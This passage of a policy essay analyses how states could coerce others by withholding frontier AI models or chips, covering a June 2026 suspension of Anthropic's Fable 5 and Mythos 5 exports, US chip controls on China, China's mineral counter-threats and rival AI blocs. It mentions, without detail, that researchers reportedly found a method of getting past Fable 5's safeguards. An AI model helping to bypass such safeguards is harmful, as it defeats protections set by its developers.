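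The figures from Narayanan's talk can illustrate how the harm from losing a foreign model grows as a country uses it more. A country that used the model in 3.5 percent of its working hours, and got 25 percent more done in each, would gain 0.035 × 0.25, or about 0.9 percent of output. If the supplier cut the country off and an open-weight model preserved four-fifths of the benefit, the country would lose the remaining fifth, or about 0.18 percent of output. If it instead used the model in 30 percent of its hours, with the same gain in each, the total gain would be 7.5 percent, and it would lose 1.5 percent of output when cut off. The harm would be more than eight times as large, although the gap between the two models would be the same.

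This raises h in the compliance condition, c < (p − q)·h. If p − q is 0.5, the largest concession the threat could extract rises from about 0.09 percent of the target's output to 0.75 percent. The target has become easier to coerce even though neither the best model nor its substitute has improved.

This calculation assumes that people who lose the better model can go back to working as they did before, which becomes less realistic as the economy absorbs AI more deeply. A factory that had rebuilt its production line around electric motors couldn't easily return to steam, and an office that has dismissed its translators, or stopped training new ones, can't return to human translation in a week. Suppose the target has no immediate substitute, uses AI in 30 percent of all working hours, and has nobody who can still do the work the old way in a tenth of those hours. Then 3 percent of the country's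 working hours would produce nothing until employers had hired or retrained people. A country can therefore lose more when AI is withdrawn than it gained by adopting it.

But a state can depend on AI without depending on one supplier. If a ministry's software lets it switch models in an afternoon, it loses only the difference in quality when a supplier cuts it off. If it has spent a year testing one model, approving it for secret documents and adapting its procedures to how that model behaves, replacing it could take months even when an equally good model is available. Another state could exploit that delay by making a threat with a short deadline. A government can shorten the delay by keeping a second model approved and ready before any dispute begins.

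The United States may already have experienced such dependence at home. Al-Ittihad reports that the US armed forces used Claude hours after the government had officially ended its use. This suggests the model had become hard to remove from military work, although an order to stop using a system may also allow time to phase it out.

A state that leads in AI may be able to threaten more harm with it well before losing access to its models would hurt other countries badly. Its ability to do harm depends mainly on how far it has absorbed AI, and its ability to coerce by withholding models depends mainly on how far the target has. Intelligence and hacking units can put a model to use while most of the world's offices are still learning how.

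Ding's theory also implies a dilemma for a possible target. A state that absorbs AI slowly has little to lose from a cut-off but risks falling behind in wealth and military strength. If it absorbs foreign models quickly, it may keep up, but it would lose more if their supplier cut it off. Running open-weight models on its own computers would ease the dilemma, though the quality would be somewhat lower.

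## Threatening to withhold models

A government can exploit another country's dependence on a foreign supplier only if it can cut off the supply. For many goods it cannot, because the buyer can buy elsewhere. Frontier models are different for now, because a few American companies run most of the best ones on servers they control, and the US government has jurisdiction over all of these companies.

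### Hubs and chokepoints

The theory of such positions comes from work on finance and telecommunications. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global economic networks centre on a few hubs, and argue that a state with authority over a hub can use it against the hub's other users. The state can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. It can also shut others out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

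One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. They regained access in 2016 after Iran accepted limits on the programme, but several lost it again in 2018 after the United States left the agreement. The first cut-off worked as part of a coercive threat because Iran could end it by complying. Assurance failed in 2018, when Iran lost access even though international inspectors still found that it was keeping to the limits.

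The other case is the internet. Farrell and Newman compare cases that differ in how much legal authority the United States has and in whether it has domestic institutions able to use it. A hub on a state's territory is of little use to that state if its officials cannot lawfully command the company that runs it. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines the concept as a condition in which an actor can exploit its network position for a bargaining advantage. This definition describes a capacity, which a state may have for years without threatening anyone.

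A frontier model that customers use over the internet is a simple kind of hub, because every request goes to the provider's servers. The provider can therefore cut customers off (the chokepoint effect) and see what they send (the panopticon effect). Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to detect misuse, and has promised to show the US government its reports on malicious users before publishing them. As the company describes them, neither arrangement gives officials customers' ordinary conversations. But a foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating positions on an American server still has to consider who could demand copies of those drafts.

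### How often sanctions work

Withholding a model to change another state's policy would be an economic sanction. Researchers have tallied past sanctions but disagree about how often they work, largely because they disagree about what counts as success. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the best-known dataset, used their judgement to score each episode on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. Robert Pape, the advocate of denial, re-examined the episodes they had classed as successes and rejected most of them, often because armed force had decided the outcome or because he found no sign that the target had conceded.

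A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, also includes threats that the sender never carried out, which can change the measured success rate a great deal. In a hypothetical set of 100 threats, 30 work at once. The sender imposes sanctions in the other 70 cases, and 14 of those targets eventually give way. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20 percent (14 of 70), while counting every threat gives 44 percent (44 of 100). The higher figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to make a threat, and the lower one is more useful if the threat has failed and the government must decide whether to carry it out.

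Both datasets began long before anyone could withhold a frontier model. The success rates Pauly collected for American threats of all kinds, between 18 and 31 percent, are a reasonable starting estimate of how often a demand would succeed if backed by a threat to cut off access to models. Anyone who expects a higher rate has to explain why a target would find models harder to replace, or more painful to lose, than oil, weapons or access to banks.

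### Eighteen days in June 2026

Foreign access to the most capable American models was growing when the US government intervened. In April about 50 organisations began using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, through Project Glasswing, a scheme that lets defenders search their own software for flaws. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join. The next day Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, based in more than 15 countries and working in fields such as power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

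Also on 2 June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), the order directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards.

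Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm. Its central requirement was that the company apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut out Americans as well because the requirement took effect immediately.

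The two sides gave different reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that he had given no details, and said it understood the real concern to be a method of getting past Fable's safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a model without its safeguards would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers reportedly found the method and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary.

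Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the winter. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. The government denies acting on a competitor's complaint. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

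Anthropic and the Commerce Department kept talking almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On the same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had received no export order. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was acting at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners who need them".

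Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. He cited a new evaluation of what he called the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing its international partners with the government.

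### Why the suspension was not coercion

The United States had not publicly asked any foreign government for anything, so the compliance condition had no c, and the order was closer to brute force than to coercion. The order hardly meets even Just Security's looser definition of AI coercion, because any influence on other nations seems to have been a by-product.

The government did put pressure on Anthropic. Lutnick's first letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He lifted the restrictions after the company, according to DW, agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Kessler then told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path set out in the executive order. This has the logic of compellence followed by deterrence, with companies as the target.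 It matters here because a government must be able to command its developers before it can use them against other states.

| What coercion needs | June 2026 | A coercive version |
|---|---|---|
| A target | All foreign nationals, wherever they lived | A named state or group of states |
| A demand | None that any state could meet | A specific act for the target to perform or stop |
| Time to comply | Immediate effect | A deadline, or a stated condition for ending the cut-off |
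| Selective harm | Every customer lost both models, Americans included | A way of excluding one country's users |
| Assurance | Access came back after the company had satisfied the government | A believable promise that compliance would restore access and keep it |

Changing the letter would be enough to turn any of the first three rows into a compellent threat. Washington could tell an ally, for example, that its users would lose the newest models in 30 days unless it dropped a tax on American technology companies. Whether the threat worked would depend on how the ally weighed the tax against the models.

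Harming only the target country is harder, though less so than the June shutdown suggests. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. An order that applied to one country's territory would be simpler to carry out, since providers already refuse service in some places. Some users would evade such a ban, as Chinese users do when they reach American models through resellers. But a central bank or an electricity company can't run its daily work through a grey-market account, so the ban would still hurt the users a coercing state cares about most.

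A government could also use a list of organisations allowed to have a model, like the one attached to the letter of 26 June, and add or remove them one at a time. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a system in which countries receive different versions of the same American model. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a milder form while the suspension was still in force. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that three diplomats described a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

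Such a scheme would begin as an inducement, but once a member relied on the models, the possibility of removal would be a threat, even if no American official ever mentioned it. The scheme would let Washington penalize one government while sparing the rest, which it could not do in June.

The weak point would still be assuring the target that it will keep its access if it complies. Kessler testified that letters of this kind don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department can therefore cut off a country's access, or restore it, within a day. The same speed would make a promise to leave access alone easy to break, and the target would know it. A treaty or a law would be more reassuring, but would take longer to make than most crises last.

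### What limits the threat

Carrying out a threat to withhold models would currently do most countries little harm. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it disappeared, and few people could have rebuilt their work around it in that time. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judges that European governments and infrastructure operators have not yet integrated American models deeply into their systems, as they have American cloud services. In the earlier example of a country that made light use of a foreign model, a cut-off cost 0.18 percent of output a year. At that rate, an eighteen-day cut-off would cost less than 0.01 percent of a year's output.

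Cyber defence is the main exception, because defenders who lose Mythos lose their head start on attackers. The June order cut off ENISA, among other bodies, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had already waited about two months longer for Mythos than the first American organisations. This harm is hard to measure, since a flaw that nobody finds may never cause damage, but it is a more plausible reason for a government to make concessions than an economic shock.

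Substitutes reduce the harm further. During the suspension, foreigners could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and open-weight models some months behind the frontier. Washington would have to restrict all the leading American developers at once to make a threat effective. The limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that Washington might be able to do this, since by 26 June the newest models of two rival companies were available only to customers known to the government. But OpenAI was already planning a general release within weeks and might have resisted an indefinite restriction.

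Cutting off users also hurts the coercing state. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, AI Frontiers compares keeping it in place to telling the company to stop building new models. A targeted threat could avoid both problems, but the developers would still lose foreign sales.

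The larger loss may come from customers who keep their access but start planning for a cut-off. Newsday (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that American AI companies could lose value if someone could switch off access to their models like a light. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10 to 30 percent more.

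Whether that premium is worth paying depends on how likely a cut-off is. As a rough example, suppose a company spends 100 a year on an American model and would lose 200 if it were suddenly unavailable. If a local service of equal quality costs an extra 10 to 30 a year, it is the better choice once the company puts the annual chance of a cut-off above 5 to 15 percent. Before June 2026, few buyers would have estimated the chance that high. Each new suspension, or public threat of one, would raise more buyers' estimates above the threshold. In practice the local service is often worse, which makes the threshold higher.

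These losses limit how often the United States could use the threat, and against whom. It could probably keep a small country cut off for a long time, because the lost revenue would be small and Americans would not notice. Cutting off the whole EU would hurt the United States much more, so European governments would have more reason to doubt the threat. The EU could also threaten to retaliate.

### The companies in the middle

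Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier models belong to companies, which need to keep their customers and have lawyers to defend themselves. Within two weeks of the June order, a customer questioned this new use of export law in a lawsuit, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned it in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Informal pressure avoids that problem. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, which leaves less for a court to strike down. But a request is easier to refuse than an order, and OpenAI agreed partly because it hoped cooperation would lead to a broad release within weeks. A company asked to abandon a profitable foreign market to support a government in a trade dispute would have less to gain from agreeing.

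Companies can also cut countries off for their own reasons. Just Security describes Elon Musk's ability to influence the fighting in Ukraine by turning Starlink satellite internet coverage on or off as a preview of the leverage that dependence on AI will give companies. This independence weakens a coercing state's assurance that compliance will be rewarded, because a government that gives in to Washington may still lose the service if the owner changes his mind.

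Ukraine has also reportedly faced a threat much closer to the coercive version of the June order. In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not agree to a deal on critical minerals. Musk denied it. If the report is right, the threat had a named target, a clear demand and an obvious way to avoid the harm. Ukraine's army also depended on Starlink at the front and had no equal substitute, whereas no country yet depends that heavily on a frontier model.

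In March 2025 the United States went further and suspended arms deliveries, intelligence sharing and Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American government portal. It resumed support within days, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The images were a small part of the suspended support, and the effect of withholding them alone is unknown. But the episode resembles Truman's threat to de Gaulle in 1945, and it suggests that cutting off a digital service can add to a threat against an ally that is fighting a war and has no other source of help.

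### How allies reacted

America's allies took offence at the June order, even though it demanded nothing of them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the order was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a weapon against traditional allies. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the order with Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist".

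EU officials mostly asked for better treatment. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission also opened talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models, because the company could no longer decide who got access.

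Close ties with Washington gave no protection. Key points out in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Britain was cut off with everyone else, although its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before release. The United States showed that it was willing to cut off even its allies, which makes later threats to do so more credible and raises p. But it also showed that an ally can lose access without having done anything wrong, which raises q. Later threats are stronger only if p has risen by more than q.

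Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers replies that cyber defence depends on the models. A government that shared Salla's view would concede nothing to regain access, although a serious attack might change its view.

The most common reply to these reassurances about low dependence is that they describe 2026 and not the years ahead. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, a column in the Oman Observer, argues that if models made and regulated in America permeate other economies, the US government will control the "on-off switch". AI Frontiers likewise expects restrictions to do more damage the more Europe relies on American AI. Both are probably right that the risk will grow, since suppliers will have years to become embedded in banks, hospitals and ministries.

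But governments have now seen a cut-off while most of them had little to lose, so they can still choose how they depend on AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Brussels was already moving to reduce its reliance on American technology and that the June order reinforced its view of Washington as unreliable. If most large users keep a second model ready, dependence on AI will grow much faster than dependence on any single supplier.

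Poorer countries have fewer ways to protect themselves. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that African governments have little capital or computing infrastructure, and that building their own could take five to ten years. Switching to Chinese models would only replace one foreign dependency with another. She recommends that African governments negotiate as a bloc, citing US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened versions abroad. Those controls failed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and companies wanted the sales.

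The same three pressures apply to frontier models, but the first is weaker. Once someone had published a strong encryption method, anyone with an ordinary computer could use it, and it did not become obsolete within months. Users of an open-weight model, by contrast, need powerful chips to run it and new releases to keep up.

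## Threatening to withhold chips, and the counter-threats

A government that loses access to a foreign model can download an open one, but it still needs chips to run it. Chips are the part of AI most like a stock of goods, because a seller can count them and nobody can copy them the way they can copy model weights.

Few firms can make the most advanced AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits. US export law covers many goods that foreign firms make with American technology, so Washington can often stop both Nvidia and those foreign firms from supplying a customer.

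Withholding chips can also cost the supplier little when chips are scarce, because another buyer will take the ones a banned customer wanted. After new American restrictions in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. But the Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but if she was right, a threat to withhold chips is more credible during a shortage.

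### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the same two shares, with less than 5 percent for the European Union and 5 percent for everyone else, but it draws on Epoch's data, so it isn't independent confirmation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses a database of chip ownership and measures chips by the electricity they need, puts China at around 11 percent.

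A company may own chips in several countries or rent them from someone else, so the location of chips does not always show who owns them. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A state with large data centres on its soil may therefore control little of what happens in them.

A country that stops receiving chips keeps the ones it has, so the harm starts small. But Stanford HAI reports that world computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with 5 percent of the total that received no more chips would have 4.5 percent after a month and 1.5 percent after a year. As with the blockades Schelling describes, the target has time to look for a way around the cut-off.

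### Slowing a rival or bargaining with it

Banning chip sales only to slow a rival is closer to brute force than to coercion. The ban becomes part of a coercive threat if the government offers to lift it in return for a concession.

The two purposes conflict. A government that believes chips will decide who leads in AI will not want to restore access to them, so the rival has little reason to expect relief if it complies. A ban also removes dependence that the government could have used later as leverage. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, recalls that some analysts defended letting Chinese companies rent American chips abroad because China might come to depend on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a similar case for selling China as many chips as possible, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az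 Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

Renting chips to a target would give a coercer more leverage than selling them, because the owner can end a rental at any time. The plan's weakness is that the target can see its purpose.

### American controls from 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Miller writes that officials already thought a lead in AI companies and data centres would strengthen America, especially against China. The officials set no condition that China could meet to end the ban, and the Biden administration widened it over the next two years.

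The Trump administration changed course several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick said at the time that the reversal was part of a trade deal under which China would release rare-earth magnets, so the halt had become a bargaining tool, whatever its original purpose.

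In December 2025, after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, each chip had to pass independent testing in the United States, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff on chips in transit. These conditions applied to companies and did not require anything of the Chinese government.

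U.S. officials allowed limited H200 sales to China partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they also hoped that the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while newer designs such as Nvidia's Blackwell stayed off limits.

China turned down much of the offer. Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, and by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 is roughly as fast as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. If China has 11 to 15 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, it has 1.9 to 2.6 million, and the chips held in Hong Kong equal a quarter to a third of that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed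 chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

By then the larger supply was rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules had not clearly stopped Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Southeast Asian countries built data centres to serve these companies. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power. Miller puts the share at a fifth and says it could reach a third in 2027.

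A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it uses covered chips to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the customer is American.

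| Date | American step | Demand that China could meet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | None announced |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Release of rare-earth magnets, according to Lutnick |
| January 2026 | Licences for H200 sales | None for the government, only conditions for sellers and buyers |
| November 2026 | Ban on large unlicensed rentals | None |

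The November rule does contain a coercive threat, but it is aimed at data centres rather than China. Those that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop those customers. If they do neither, they risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist. This is coercive because the data centres face a specific demand with a deadline, and can avoid the penalty by complying. The Commerce Department also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

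The rule also lets a chip supplier set conditions on chips already installed, since a data centre may need a new licence when it changes whom it serves. A threat to stop deliveries usually leaves those chips alone. If Washington can enforce the rule, the harm could be sudden, because China could lose up to a quarter of its computing power when the 90 days end in February.

Enforcement is uncertain. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split inside the government, and notes that the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. Trump suggested that month that China might be able to buy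 Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Infostart reports that Nvidia told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it would not deliver advanced chips, though it was unclear whether this was temporary. Expansión's *Nvidia refuerza control de chips de IA hacia China* (2026) says the company is also asking buyers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use its chips remotely.

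### China's answer in 2025

China's main counter-threat is to withhold minerals. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of car motors, missiles and other machines. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and 36 percent of its mined antimony.

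In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration widened its chip controls. The larger confrontation began in April 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world, partly to get better terms of trade. China responded with its own tariffs and a licensing system for seven rare earths. Within weeks, car makers were short of rare-earth magnets, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week.

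The two governments agreed in May to cut their tariffs. The United States then accused China of holding back rare-earth licences, and restricted sales of chip-design software, aircraft-engine parts and other goods. By July both had released much of what they were withholding, and the H20 was back on sale.

The United States and China repeated the exchange in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China broadened its rare-earth controls to more metals and to some foreign products that contained them. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November, but he and Xi agreed on a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

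| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Withdraw the October rare-earth controls | Withdraw the ownership rule and the new tariffs |
| Threat | An extra 100 percent tariff | Loss of rare earths needed by factories and armed forces |
| Concessions | Suspended the ownership rule for a year, dropped the threatened tariff and halved another from 20 to 10 percent | Suspended the October controls and the 2024 mineral ban for a year, and promised to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl ingredients |
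| Kept in place | The main bans on advanced chips | The rare-earth licensing system from April |

Each side coerced the other, and both gave way. The Straits Times judges that the mineral controls helped make Washington back down, which seems right, since an American government suspended a control that it had justified on security grounds. But neither side conceded much. Each mostly gave up measures it had introduced or threatened in the previous few weeks, and kept the controls it cared about most. Trump approved H200 sales to China soon afterwards, but it is hard to credit that decision to Chinese pressure, because Huang had lobbied for it and the United States hoped the sales would slow Chinese chipmaking.

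Neither government repealed its measures. A suspension keeps the threat available, and the other side can count on relief only until the next renewal is due. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of the mineral ban by just two months, to 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that this roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. China still bans exports to American military users.

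The United States issued its rental rule a few days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, yet on 24 November it left the mineral ban suspended. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, says that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck a truce that China had worked hard for. China's leverage had reversed an American escalation in 2025, but it didn't deter another one a year later. It may have delayed or softened other measures, since American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the summit.

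### Smuggling and substitution

Chinese companies can also try to get around the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. But the patterns don't show where the chips were, and the developers could have rented them in Malaysia, apparently within the rules at the time. The study is therefore better evidence that Chinese developers had access to banned chips than that anyone smuggled them.

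American officials take smuggling seriously. Mint reports that Washington is sending export-control officers to its embassies, and that the rental rule could set off a rush to move chips from Southeast Asia into China. Such a rush is plausible because the chips are small and valuable, and the data centres that hold them are about to lose customers. For a coercer, how many chips are smuggled matters more than whether any are. Smuggled chips reduce h, but a company that needs tens of thousands for one cluster is easier to notice than one that needs a few hundred.

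China's own chips may do more to weaken the threat in the long run. Tom's Hardware says Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best-known alternative in late 2025, is behind Nvidia's products but increasingly good enough for government and commercial use. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of world computing power as small but growing. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia who supports controls on the best chips, accepts that the controls led China's government to invest more in its own industry.

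Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it is willing to accept slower progress now in return for less dependence on American chips later. Chinese companies bear part of the burden. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rental rule "sets everyone back in China". The controls can therefore hold back Chinese AI even while they make later coercion harder, because every company that learns to use Huawei's chips has less to fear from the next American ban.

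### Membership of a bloc as a conditional offer

The United States and China have also tried to organise other countries around their own technology. Washington launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on the AI supply chain, in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 24 members, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that 29 countries signed the agreement.

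Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and it wants investment from both powers. Business Standard reports a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build data centres there. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments. It said Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The department has since said publicly that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision.

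This is a conditional inducement for countries outside Pax Silica, but a compellent threat to Kazakhstan, which is already a member. Washington set out the condition only after Kazakhstan had joined WAICO, too late to deter the move, so it now has to get Kazakhstan to leave WAICO or make its membership there meaningless.

The demand is vague because nobody has defined "substantive engagement". AI Central observes that Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy, chips and manufacturing, while WAICO deals with standards, regulation and training, so a country can belong to both without formal contradiction. The vagueness may suit both governments. Kazakhstan could stay in WAICO, do little there and call that compliance, and Washington could accept it without admitting a retreat. The vagueness also makes compliance hard to prove.

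The threatened harm is unclear as well. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, which may be valuable but don't guarantee a supply of chips. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch, yet the November rule put it among the five countries that need licences. If a founding member can't count on its deliveries, other countries have less reason to give anything up for membership. Exclusion would hurt more if Washington tied chip licences to membership, and Kazakhstan's data-centre plans would then be at risk.

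Only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both groups. The small overlap may not be a result of the American position, because it was already this small in August, before Washington sent its letter, and many of America's close allies would probably have stayed out of WAICO anyway. Other governments hedge through what they buy. Business Standard reports that Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia chips, while its AI company Humain has launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Indonesia has joined WAICO and wants to use the best of both systems, and Singapore is considering membership. Japan, a close American ally, will not rule out cheaper Chinese models for low-risk work, according to the Japanese professor Takahiro Tsuchiya.

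Hedging with Chinese models is also risky. The Straits Times reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

### What the targets can do, and what it costs

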